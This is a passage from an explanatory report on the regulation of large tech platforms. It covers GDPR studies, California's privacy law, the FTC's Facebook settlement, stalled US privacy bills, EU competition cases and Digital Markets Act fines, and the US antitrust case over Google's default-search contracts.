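The clearest gain is that people have rights they can use. Anyone in Europe can ask a platform for a copy of their data or tell it to delete the data, and some companies extended these tools to users elsewhere. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), a study of online travel sites by Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz, found that the number of consumers visible to a company that tracked visitors across those sites fell by about 12.5%. This suggests that a fair number of people refused tracking when they had the choice.

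Companies also kept less data. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European and American customers of a large cloud-computing provider. They estimated that the GDPR led European firms to store 26% less data and process 15% less than comparable American firms. The study covered many kinds of firms, so its result does not show that the largest platforms cut back.

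Users had to click through more consent notices but often gained little privacy. In 2018 most websites that asked for consent offered a quick "OK" and hid refusal behind a "More Options" button, and many loaded tracking cookies before the visitor had answered. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) cites several studies of these practices.

### Whether the law helped the largest companies

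Johnson and colleagues studied vendors, the outside companies that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. Throughout 2018 they used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors than small ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share.

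A rule can have this effect without giving a large company any new business. Suppose 100 websites each use Google and one small vendor, so Google has half of the 200 connections. If 50 sites drop their small vendor to reduce their legal risk, Google still has 100 connections, but these are now two-thirds of the remaining 150.

Websites may choose a large vendor because it earns them more money or because they trust it to comply with the law. A large vendor can also combine data from its own services, while small ones depend more on data that other companies share, and the GDPR makes sharing risky. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose whether or not sites asked for consent, which suggests that the websites caused the change, rather than visitors consenting more readily to familiar names.

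The study measured connections rather than prices or revenue, and it had no clean control group because the law applies to any site with European visitors. But three-quarters of the drop in vendor use came within two days of the deadline, which is hard to explain without the law.

The harm to competition was mostly temporary, but this is only a limited defense of the law because the reduction in tracking was temporary too. By the end of 2018, both vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. Only advertising still differed, with vendor use 6% lower than before and concentration 6.3% higher.

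A better defense of the law is that authorities had barely enforced it. They imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and in a survey that year 21 of 30 authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Websites may have cut vendors because they feared fines, then brought them back when no fines followed.

Later evidence on web traffic makes it harder to blame weak enforcement for the GDPR's harm to websites. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), which covers 6,387 websites and 2.6 trillion visits, estimates that the GDPR reduced weekly visits by 4.88% after three months and 10.02% after 18 months. The smallest sites were hurt most, although nearly a quarter of all sites gained visitors, and the losses grew with enforcement. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) likewise finds that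 concentration among websites rose most in the first three to nine months and that the increase was still present after a year and a half. Stricter enforcement might therefore have protected privacy better while reducing small sites' traffic even more.

Many websites count visitors with the same tools that the GDPR restricts, so a visitor who refuses tracking can disappear from the statistics while still reading the page. SIEPR's *Balancing act*, in which Goldberg explains this problem, notes that if it accounted for the whole measured drop in traffic, the law would be working as intended. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver later found a 12% drop in page views and a 13% drop in online sales revenue, according to *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024), but the true losses were probably smaller.

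The largest estimate of harm comes from a study of phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%.

Most of the apps that left presumably had few users. The apps that were never launched matter more, because developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. That number should have stayed about the same if the law had deterred only bad ideas. Janßen and colleagues use a model of the market to estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

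That last figure depends on the model and leaves out the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect. The apps did become less intrusive, though this trend had already begun. As with websites, there was no good comparison group, so other changes in the Play Store in 2018 could account for part of the drop. A survey of 650 German developers suggests that the effect was real but smaller. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Developers who had gone out of business could not answer, so the survey may understate the damage.

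Together these studies suggest that the GDPR cost small companies more than large ones, at least for a time, but they do not show that it made Google and Facebook more profitable. The costs also did not fall on all online businesses. Vincent Lefrere and colleagues, in *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?*, compared European and American news and media sites and found slightly fewer page views per visitor on the European sites but no significant loss of content.

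### How California passed a law in months

In 2017 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, began a campaign to put a privacy law to California's voters. Facebook, Google and several telecommunications companies each gave $200,000 to oppose it. After the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Facebook stopped supporting the opposition, and Mactaggart submitted more than 600,000 signatures. He then offered to drop the measure if legislators passed a similar bill by June 28, 2018, the last day he could withdraw it from the November ballot.

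Legislators introduced and passed the bill within days, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on the day of the deadline. The ballot measure would have let consumers sue for up to five times as much per violation as the bill did, Fortune (2018) reported. Companies also preferred a bill because legislators can amend their own laws far more easily than laws that voters have passed. AEI's *Cambridge Analytica* notes that the act mentions the scandal by name.

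The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to know what data a company collects and with whom it shares it, to have the data deleted, and to forbid its sale. Consumers can sue over data breaches for up to $750 per violation, while the state's attorney general handles other violations. The law is weaker than the GDPR because a company needs no legal basis to collect data and may sell an adult's data until they object. In 2020 voters approved a second Mactaggart measure, which extended the right to object to cover data sharing for targeted advertising and created a dedicated privacy agency.

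A theory from Culpepper and the political scientist Taeku Lee fits these events. In *Billionaire Backlash*, they argue that corporate lobbying usually defeats public opinion because most people hold their views weakly. A scandal turns a vague preference into outrage, and for a while legislators find it embarrassing to side with the company. This opens a "window of opportunity for policy entrepreneurs" such as Reding, as the book puts it in a passage quoted by Prospect. They first noticed the pattern when studying the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

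The theory explains why Facebook stopped fighting Mactaggart's measure, but the scandal did not produce the measure. Scandals seem to help legislation most where someone has already written it. Mactaggart had a complete text, enough money to collect signatures, and a deadline after which the companies would face something worse. Europe had a draft in committee when Snowden's disclosures came out. In Washington, the Cambridge Analytica scandal led to hearings and a fine but no privacy law. Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, an interview with Culpepper and Lee, describes scandals' record of leading to policy as mixed, especially in the United States.

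### The $5 billion settlement

The United States had no general privacy law, so the FTC had to punish Facebook for breaking a 2012 settlement, in which the company had agreed not to mislead users about their privacy. The FTC concluded that Facebook had misled them, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, which the agency said was almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere. It was also more than twice the GDPR's maximum fine of 4% of annual revenue, which would have been about $2.2 billion based on Facebook's 2018 revenue.

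The settlement set rules for 20 years. Facebook had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, review new products for privacy risks and submit to an outside assessor. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter and could face penalties for a false statement. Facebook could no longer target advertising with phone numbers that people had given for account security.

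The commissioners approved these terms by three votes to two. The dissenters, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, objected that Facebook could still decide how much data to collect and how to use it, and that the settlement protected the company and its executives from other claims. The majority replied that a court would probably not have ordered as much, and that a trial would have taken years.

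When news of the $5 billion penalty leaked on July 12, Facebook's share price rose by almost 2%, to its highest level in about a year. The penalty was less than a month's revenue at the company's 2019 rate. Facebook had warned in April that it might pay that much, and the share price already reflected the warning, so the rise does not mean that the sum was trivial. It suggests that investors had feared limits on the advertising business and were relieved to learn that there would be few.

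### Why Congress has not passed a general law

Federal privacy bills keep failing over the same two issues, according to Legis1, a service that tracks legislation. Republicans and most companies want a federal law to override state laws (preemption) so that businesses face one set of rules. Democrats fear that this would replace strong state protections with weaker ones. The parties also disagree about whether individuals should be able to sue.

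Illinois shows why the right to sue matters. A 2008 state law lets people claim at least $1,000 when a company collects their fingerprints or face scans without consent. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit over its photo-tagging feature, and in November 2021 it announced it would shut down its face-recognition system and delete more than a billion face templates. Business groups argue that such suits mostly enrich lawyers and can threaten a company over a technical violation. After a 2023 ruling, the hamburger chain White Castle estimated it might owe $17 billion for scanning its own employees' fingerprints.

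The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 was a compromise that would have overridden most state privacy laws while allowing some private lawsuits. It passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 but never reached the House floor. The House speaker, Nancy Pelosi of California, said that it did not guarantee the protections Californians already had, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill, thought its enforcement was too weak.

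In April 2024 Cantwell and a leading House Republican, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, proposed another compromise, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). House Republican leaders opposed letting individuals sue under the bill, and civil rights groups withdrew their support after its sponsors removed protections against discrimination. In June the committee canceled a vote on the bill minutes before the session.

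House Republicans then wrote a bill on their own. The SECURE Data Act, which John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced in April 2026, would give people the right to correct or delete their data and to refuse its sale or its use in targeted advertising. Companies would need permission to process sensitive data. Under one of its two thresholds, the bill would cover businesses with data on more than 200,000 consumers a year and annual revenue of at least $25 million, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act* (2026). That would spare many small companies costs like those the GDPR imposed.

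The bill would override state laws on the matters it covers and would not let individuals sue. At a hearing in June, Democrats objected that Californians would no longer be able to delete their data from all data brokers in one step, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said companies could keep using data as they liked if they disclosed this in policies that few people read. Some Republicans also had doubts, including Cliff Bentz of Oregon, who admitted to scrolling through such policies and clicking "yes".

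Meanwhile, 22 states have passed privacy laws of their own, but many of these are less of a threat to the companies than they might seem. The *Data Privacy Report* (2023) by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, describes lobbyists giving state legislators complete bills that resemble Virginia's law. That law defines sensitive data narrowly, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The companies can then cite the growing patchwork of state laws as a reason for Congress to override them all, including California's.

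LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) shows that the bill was still in committee in late August 2026. By October, Congress had three rival general privacy bills and no agreement on whether to preempt state laws or allow private lawsuits, according to *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), an article by Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software. The article counts 49 federal privacy proposals since the start of 2025, two of which have become law. One covers intimate images posted without the subject's consent, the other covers the sale of mortgage applicants' data, and neither limits what a platform may collect about its users.

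## 2010 to 2026: European competition cases and the Digital Markets Act

The GDPR limits what a platform may do with people's data, but not how it treats the businesses that depend on it. In Europe, competition law governed that treatment. It allows a company to hold a dominant position but prohibits abusing it. To act against a company, the European Commission must define a market, show that the company dominates it, and then show that particular conduct was abusive. The longest such case against a large platform concerned shopping searches.

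### Google Shopping

Price-comparison sites list different shops' prices for a product and earn a fee when a visitor clicks through to a shop. Many of their visitors come from search engines. In 2006 Foundem, a British comparison site founded by Adam and Shivaun Raff, almost vanished from Google's results soon after its launch. Google ran its own comparison service, later called Google Shopping. Foundem complained to the European Commission in 2009, and the Commission opened a formal inquiry in November 2010.

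The Commission first tried to settle, but rejected several offers from Google as insufficient. In 2014 the European Parliament voted 384 to 174 for a non-binding resolution calling for Google's breakup (Eckardt 2024, *EU digital law and the digital platform economy*). In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion.

The European Commission had found that Google put its own comparison-shopping service in a box with pictures at or near the top of the page, while its ranking software pushed rival services down. The highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results, and about 95% of clicks go to the first. Traffic to some rivals had suddenly fallen by 85% in Britain and by up to 92% in Germany. Google replied that shoppers liked the pictures and that its real competitors were Amazon and eBay. The EU's General Court largely upheld the decision in 2021. The Court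 of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024, almost 14 years after the inquiry began.

Rivals gained little from this victory. The fine went to the EU budget, and Foundem had closed its site in 2016. The Commission had ordered Google to treat rivals equally but left it to decide how. Google let other comparison services bid for places in its shopping box against Google Shopping, which it ran as a separate unit. If a shop pays a comparison service 50 cents for each visitor, and bidding raises the price of a place to 40 cents a click, the service keeps 10 cents and Google gets 40. Google Shopping has to bid too, but its payments stay within the same group of companies.

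Google says this arrangement has produced billions of clicks for more than 800 comparison services. Many mainly place advertisements for shops and have few visitors of their own, so they pose little threat to Google. Rivals that wanted compensation had to sue for it themselves. In November 2025 a Berlin court awarded the German comparison service Idealo about €465 million, roughly a seventh of what it had asked for, and Google said it would appeal.

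The Commission's other early cases against Google were just as slow. In 2018 it fined the company €4.34 billion for contracts that made phone manufacturers favor Google Search and the Chrome browser on Android. The General Court cut the fine to €4.125 billion, and the Court of Justice confirmed that sum only on July 2, 2026, according to Willkie's *CJEU upholds European Commission’s €4.1 billion fine on Google for anticompetitive practices* (2026). In 2019 the Commission imposed a third fine, of €1.49 billion, over Google's advertising contracts with other websites. The General Court annulled it in 2024, and the Irish Examiner's *Google hit with €890m fine by EU* reports that the Commission has appealed.

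### The turn to rules set in advance

By 2019 several governments had asked experts whether competition law could cope with large platforms. Eckardt compares reports written for the Commission, the British and Australian governments and the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. All found existing law inadequate, but most recommended repairing it. The Commission's advisers, for example, proposed that dominant platforms should more often have to prove that their conduct was harmless.

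The British report, led by Barack Obama's former chief economic adviser Jason Furman, went further. It recommended a code of conduct for companies with "strategic market status", which would apply before anyone had proved an abuse. Germany published a similar draft law in October 2019. Eckardt thinks this may have hurried the Commission, which did not want national authorities to take over the subject.

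The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) on December 15, 2020. The European Parliament approved it by 588 votes to 11, and it became law in September 2022, 21 months after the proposal. Google's appeal of the Shopping fine took about four times as long. The large platforms lobbied hard but barely changed the text. Eckardt therefore sees no sign that they captured the process, though other companies that stood to gain may have lobbied in the opposite direction.

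### How the Digital Markets Act works

The DMA covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, marketplaces, app stores, social networks, messaging, operating systems, browsers and online advertising. The Commission designates the companies behind the most important ones as gatekeepers, because businesses depend on them to reach customers. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Markets Act*, sets out the numerical thresholds. A company presumably qualifies if it meets both of these conditions:

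- It had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU revenue in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and it offers the same service in at least three EU countries.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, and at least 10,000 business users a year.

A company that passes the thresholds must notify the Commission, which has 45 working days to decide whether to designate it as a gatekeeper. The company can argue that it is not a gatekeeper, and the Commission can designate a company below the thresholds after an investigation. Designations apply to individual services rather than whole companies, so Apple's App Store is on the list but iMessage is not. The Commission designated Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance (which owned TikTok), Meta and Microsoft in September 2023,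 and Booking in May 2024.

Several companies went to court. ByteDance argued that its market value came mostly from China, and lost in 2024. In June 2026, a court partly sided with Meta in another dispute over the DMA, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026). In July, the General Court upheld the designation of Apple's App Store and iPhone operating system, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

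Gatekeepers have six months after designation to comply with a long list of duties. The main ones are these:

- They may not rank their own services above similar services from rivals (self-preferencing).
- They must let people remove most pre-installed apps and change default settings easily. Some must also show a choice screen, a list from which users pick a browser or search engine.
- They must let other companies' apps and devices work with their phones as well as their own do, and open their messaging services to rivals that ask (interoperability).
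- They must let sellers and app developers offer lower prices elsewhere and tell customers about them (steering).
- They may not combine personal data from separate services without the user's consent.

The rule on lower prices covers the kind of conduct the FTC accuses Amazon of in the United States. To stop such conduct under the DMA, the Commission only has to show that a gatekeeper has broken a rule, without defining a market or showing harm. The gatekeeper must be able to demonstrate that it complies. But the rules are rigid. As Eckardt notes, almost the same list applies to very different businesses, and a harmful new practice may not be on it.

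Each gatekeeper publishes a compliance report every year and answers questions about it at a public workshop. Most enforcement takes place in private talks between the Commission and the companies. If these fail, the Commission can specify in detail what a company must do, or open a non-compliance case, which should take about 12 months. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual revenue, or 20% for a repeated offense. The Commission can add payments of up to 5% of average daily revenue for each day of delay. For systematic violations, it can order a company to sell part of its business or forbid it from buying other companies.

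### The fines from April 2025 to July 2026

The duties took effect on March 7, 2024. Within three weeks the Commission had opened cases against Apple, Meta and Google. One case, about default browsers on iPhones, ended without a fine because Apple redesigned its choice screen. The others led to these decisions:

| Service and date | Fine | Conduct | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store, April 2025 | €500 million | Restricting developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere | Changed its terms and appealed |
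| Facebook and Instagram, April 2025 | €200 million | Making users accept tracking or pay | Added a third option and appealed |
| Google Search, July 2026 | €460 million | Showing Google's own services more prominently | Tested new layouts and considered an appeal |
| Google Play, July 2026 | €430 million | Restricting developers' outside offers and charging too much for them | Changed its fees and considered an appeal |

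Apple had 60 days to remove its restrictions. It introduced new terms in June 2025, just before daily penalties could start, and then appealed. Apple said in a statement in The Verge's *Apple appeals its $580 million EU penalty* that the Commission was "mandating how we run our store" and imposing terms that confused developers.

Meta offered users the same choice between tracking and a monthly fee that had caused trouble under the GDPR. The Commission objected that users who refused tracking should get an equivalent service that used less of their data. According to Verdict, the fine covered only March to November 2024 because Meta then introduced a version with less personalized ads. Agence Europe's *Meta and Apple criticise European Commission’s approach* (2025) says Meta complained in its 2025 compliance report that the Commission's demands went beyond the DMA. But in January 2026 Meta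 began offering Europeans a clearer choice between two free options, sharing all their data for ads or sharing less.

The Google decisions took 28 months, more than twice the intended time. *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) mentions reports that the Commission had delayed them for fear of Donald Trump's reaction, which EU officials denied. The Commission found that Google still gave its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results better positions, pictures and filters than rivals' results. Google was therefore still engaging in the kind of conduct that the Commission began investigating in 2010, although the DMA had made the case much easier to prove.

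The Commission gave Google until September 21, 2026 to comply. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes the layouts Google was testing for shopping, hotels and flights as "substantial progress towards compliance". The Commission and Google were still discussing how the rule applies to the AI-written answers Google puts above its links.

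Google argued that it would have to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants, according to PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026). The objection is serious because travelers may well prefer to see a hotel's price at once. Google had also said in 2024 that earlier changes under the DMA cut free clicks from its pages to hotels' own websites by up to 30%. If travelers went to booking sites instead, some of the benefit went to intermediaries that charge hotels a commission. But the figure came from Google's own data, and Google had chosen the design that produced the loss.

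Critics of Google thought the fines, which were far below the 10% ceiling, were too small. Johannes Reck, who runs the travel-booking company GetYourGuide, wanted recurring fines that would make compliance cheaper than delay. His company competes with Google for travelers' attention, but his reasoning applies to any gatekeeper, because recurring fines add up until the conduct stops.

The Commission can also specify what companies must do, and on July 16, 2026, a week before the fines, it issued two binding decisions for Google (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). From January 2027 Google must share anonymized search data with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web. Search engines are improved using data on what people type and which results they click, and only Google can collect such data on a very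 large scale. From July 2027 Google must also let rival AI assistants use Android functions now reserved for its own, such as starting by voice command and booking a taxi through an app. These orders may affect Google's position more than the fines do, because they reduce advantages that rivals cannot easily build for themselves.

### The advertising technology case

The older competition law still applies alongside the DMA. In September 2025, after a four-year investigation, the Commission used that law to fine Google €2.95 billion over the technology that sells advertising space on other companies' websites. When someone opens a news page, the publisher's software offers the empty space to several exchanges, where advertisers' software bids for it in a fraction of a second. Google owns leading tools for publishers and advertisers, as well as the largest exchange between them.

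The Commission found that Google had used this position to favor its own exchange. For example, its publisher tool gave the exchange the value of the best rival bid in advance. If that bid was €2.00, Google's exchange could win with €2.01, even if its advertiser would have paid €3.00. The rival exchange lost the sale, and the publisher missed the chance of a higher price. Google called the decision wrong and said it would appeal.

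A new rule of conduct may not solve this problem, because outsiders cannot easily see what happens inside millions of rapid auctions, and Google would still profit from favoring itself. The Commission therefore took the preliminary view that only selling part of the business would end the conflict of interest. In November 2025 Google offered changes to its products but no sale, and a year after the fine it still owned all the parts. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, reported in September 2026 that the Commission's view was still only preliminary, and that an American judge had just refused to order a sale in a parallel case.

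### How much changed for users and rivals

The best evidence of an effect comes from browser choice screens. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) compared the change in browser use in places that got the screens with the change over the same period in places that did not (a difference-in-differences design). From 15 months after the rule took effect, use of the Firefox browser was 113% higher on iPhones than it would otherwise have been, and 12% higher on Android. One likely reason for the gap is that many existing iPhone users saw the screen when they opened Apple's Safari browser, while Android showed it mainly on newly set-up phones.

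Some of the economists' co-authors worked for Mozilla, which makes Firefox, but the result is hard to attribute to Firefox's general popularity because of the large difference between the two systems. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that someone picks Firefox through a choice screen every ten seconds, or about 3.2 million times a year. But the increase started from a low level. If one iPhone user in 100 used Firefox before, a 113% rise would make it about two in 100. Choice screens helped small browsers considerably but did not endanger Safari or Chrome.

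Apple had also long required every iPhone browser to use Apple's own engine, the software that turns code into a visible page. The DMA obliges it to allow other engines. In *The Digital Markets Act is delivering real wins*, Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns for competition between browsers, welcomes the gains from choice screens but says the rule on engines has not yet worked. Competing browsers on iPhones therefore still depend on Apple for many functions.

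People used their new control over data more than their new choice of browsers. For some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users refused to let the company combine their data, and in some situations up to 90% refused, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies. Far fewer people took their data elsewhere. In a union of some 450 million people, the Commission counted "thousands" of users of the new transfer tools and about 40 outside companies connected to the tools.

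Rival app stores such as AltStore, Aptoide and the Epic Games Store now operate on iPhones, where Apple had never allowed them. Apple's early terms discouraged developers from using these stores. A developer who did so owed Apple €0.50 a year for each installation above one million, so an app with five million installations would have cost €2 million a year however little it earned. Apple later made exceptions for small developers, and in June 2025 it announced that it would replace the charge with a percentage of sales. The software company MacPaw still closed its iPhone store, Setapp Mobile, in February 2026, blaming Apple's complex and changing terms.

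Fees for steering have fallen too, but perhaps not enough to matter. Google traditionally took 30% of sales through its Play store. Kirkwood reports that under terms that began on June 30, 2026, it takes 10% of subscriptions that developers sell through outside links, and 15% of such sales for games in one of its programs. But Google had already cut its normal fee for subscriptions to 15% in 2022, which left a developer with €8.50 from a €10 subscription. A developer that now sends the customer to its own site pays Google €1 and a card company perhaps 30 cents, and keeps €8.70. The extra 20 cents leaves little room for a discount that would persuade customers to leave the app to pay.

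Lower fees do not necessarily lead to lower prices for consumers. A 2025 study that Apple commissioned from the consultancy Analysis Group found that European developers kept or raised prices on 91% of products after their commissions fell. Apple had an obvious interest in the result, and the study covered only a few months. Developers might also spend the savings on better apps. Still, nobody has shown that the DMA has made apps noticeably cheaper.

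In its first review, published in April 2026, the European Commission concluded that the DMA was "fit for purpose" and needed no amendment. It cited the growth of new browsers, app stores, the messaging service BirdyChat, which can exchange messages with WhatsApp, and better information for advertisers about what they pay. The *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026) also acknowledges that some gatekeepers chose approaches that delayed or limited compliance.

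The Commission was judging a law it had proposed and now enforces, and much of its evidence describes the options available rather than how many people use them. Two years is also a short time for a market to change. In its response, *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil-liberties groups, accepted that the law had potential but blamed weak enforcement and political interference for the gatekeepers' continued dominance.

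### Evasion, security and delayed features

BEUC, the European consumer organization, made the most detailed case that companies comply in form only. Its *Cosmetic compliance*, published on November 17, 2026, summarizes evidence it sent to the Commission between June 2025 and June 2026. BEUC concluded that all the gatekeepers except Booking probably still violated the DMA, and that most of them often used biased screens or psychological pressure to discourage people from choosing alternatives. It also found that companies resisted most where a duty threatened their main source of income, as with Meta on consent to data use, Apple on steering and rival app stores, Google on self-preferencing, and Amazon on sellers' prices.

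These are an advocacy group's allegations, not court findings, and the evidence predates the July decisions against Google. But BEUC had praised the choice screens in an earlier report, so it was not hostile to everything the companies did. The pattern BEUC describes also fits the fines, which concerned commissions, advertising and search results rather than matters such as the right to delete an app.

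The companies say much of what looks like obstruction protects users. Apple says that apps from outside its store are more likely to contain malware or fraud, and that other companies have used the interoperability rules to ask for sensitive data such as the contents of people's notifications. The DMA allows security measures that are necessary and proportionate, and Apple still checks apps from other stores for malicious code. The dispute is often about particular warnings and steps. A warning can help people decide if it describes a specific danger, but it mainly protects Apple if it appears for every rival and never for Apple's own services.

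Apple also says it has to delay features in Europe because it must first make them work with other companies' products. In 2024 it withheld its Apple Intelligence tools and a function for controlling an iPhone from a Mac. In 2025 it delayed live translation through its AirPods earphones. In June 2026 a delay to its new AI version of Siri made the DMA a concern for ordinary consumers, according to Euronews' *The EU’s Digital Markets Act* (2026).

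These delays deprive Europeans of features on phones they have paid for. But Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones about six months after its American launch, and the AirPods translation also arrived within months, without any change in the law, so the delays do not show that the rules are unworkable. Apple decides when to release a feature and gains politically if users blame Brussels for the wait, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a delay was technically necessary. Europeans still could not control an iPhone from a Mac a year after that feature launched elsewhere, which suggests that some losses may last.

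The same duties have also produced features that Apple had not offered before. Apple and Google are building a tool to move messages, photos and passwords between iPhones and Android phones, and began testing it in December 2025. Open Web Advocacy also credits Apple's compliance work with enabling wireless file sharing between the two, and Apple has not blocked that sharing outside Europe.

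## 2017 to 2026: the American antitrust cases

The United States has no equivalent of the DMA. Its main law against monopolies is Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890. Like European competition law, it allows a company to be dominant. The government must prove that a company has monopoly power in a defined market, and that it gained or kept that power by means other than competing well. How hard this is to prove depends largely on what judges count as harm.

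### The argument over consumer welfare

Since the late 1970s, American courts have mostly judged antitrust cases by whether a company's conduct hurts consumers through higher prices, lower output or worse quality, a test known as the consumer welfare standard. Its best-known advocate was Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, who argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that earlier courts had protected small businesses from more efficient rivals at shoppers' expense.

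In January 2017 Lina Khan, then a law student at Yale, criticized the consumer welfare standard in an article titled *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*. One of Khan's examples was Quidsi, which ran Diapers.com. After Quidsi turned down an offer from Amazon in 2009, Amazon cut its prices for baby products by up to 30%. Quidsi estimated that Amazon would lose $100 million on diapers in three months. Quidsi gave in and sold itself to Amazon in 2010.

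Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, low prices violate antitrust law only if the company sells below cost and is likely to recover its losses later by charging more. Khan argued that this test doesn't suit platforms, because their investors will accept years of losses in return for growth, and because platforms can recover the money from someone else, such as the sellers who depend on them. She wanted judges to consider a market's structure as well as its prices, or Congress to regulate dominant platforms somewhat like railroads or electricity companies.

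Defenders of the standard replied that it already covers quality and innovation, that low prices are a real benefit, and that a looser test would let judges punish companies for being big. The standard does cover quality and innovation in principle, but quality is much harder to measure than price, which matters a great deal when a service is free. The government had already sued Google and Facebook when Khan became chair of the FTC in June 2021, a post she held until January 2025.

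### The House report and the failed bills

In June 2019 a House subcommittee led by David Cicilline, a Rhode Island Democrat, began investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. In October 2020 its Democratic staff concluded, in a report of about 450 pages, that all four companies had monopoly power and had abused it. The investigators had obtained internal messages, including one from 2008 in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". The staff recommended barring dominant platforms from competing with the businesses that depend on them, and presuming that the platforms' acquisitions were illegal. Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, agreed with much of the diagnosis but not with splitting up the companies.

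Two of the bills that followed had provisions similar to the DMA's. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products in ways that materially harmed competition. The Open App Markets Act would have let people install apps from outside Apple's and Google's stores, and let developers use other payment systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the first by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022 and the second by 20 to 2 in February.

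Neither bill got a vote in the full Senate. The companies and their trade groups spent heavily on advertisements, some of which warned that the first bill would ruin Amazon Prime. Several Democrats worried that the bill would let people sue a platform for discrimination if it removed hate speech or false medical claims, while some Republicans liked the bill for the same reason. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, said the bill lacked the 60 votes it needed, though its sponsors thought they had them. Because he never scheduled a vote, no senator had to go on record against it.

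In November 2022 Republicans won the House, and Jim Jordan of Ohio, who opposed the bills, was in line to lead its Judiciary Committee. That December Congress passed only higher fees for reviewing large mergers and a rule that helped states keep antitrust suits in the courts they had chosen. Any limits on the platforms' market power would have to come from lawsuits.

### Google's payments for default search

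In October 2020, two weeks after the House report, the Justice Department and 11 states sued Google over the contracts that made it the default search engine on most phones and browsers. Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 to be the default in Safari, according to PPC Land, and it had similar contracts with Mozilla, phone makers and wireless carriers.

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He reasoned that its contracts to be the default search engine reinforced its dominance in a cycle. Most people never change a default, so the contracts sent Google about half of all American searches. Rivals that received few searches had little data to improve with, so their results stayed worse. Google could therefore charge advertisers more and use the profits to pay for the next round of contracts.

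Google says people use its search engine because they prefer it. In its appeal brief, which PPC Land summarizes, the company points out that Windows computers come with Microsoft's Edge browser and Bing search engine, yet 80% of searches on them go to Google, largely because people download Chrome. Many Firefox users also switched back to Google after Mozilla made Yahoo the default in 2014. But Mehta had found that about 80% of searches within Edge go to Bing. The two figures are compatible because people who care about their search engine replace a default they dislike, while most others use whatever they find. Google's contracts gave it nearly all of that second group on phones.

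The government wanted Google to sell Chrome. In September 2025 Mehta refused, and he adopted only some of the other proposals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the Google case gives his reasons:

| Government's proposal | Decision | Mehta's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sell Chrome, and possibly Android later | Refused | Google had not used either to carry out the illegal restraints |
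| Ban exclusive contracts | Ordered, including for Google's AI apps | Exclusive contracts were the violation |
| Ban all payments for default placement | Refused | It would badly hurt browser and phone makers, and consumers |
| Share search data with rivals | Ordered in part | It takes away some of what Google gained illegally |
| Show users a choice of search engines | Refused | Nobody had shown that choice screens help search rivals |
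| Stop Google from favoring its own products | Refused | It had no basis in the law or the facts of the case |

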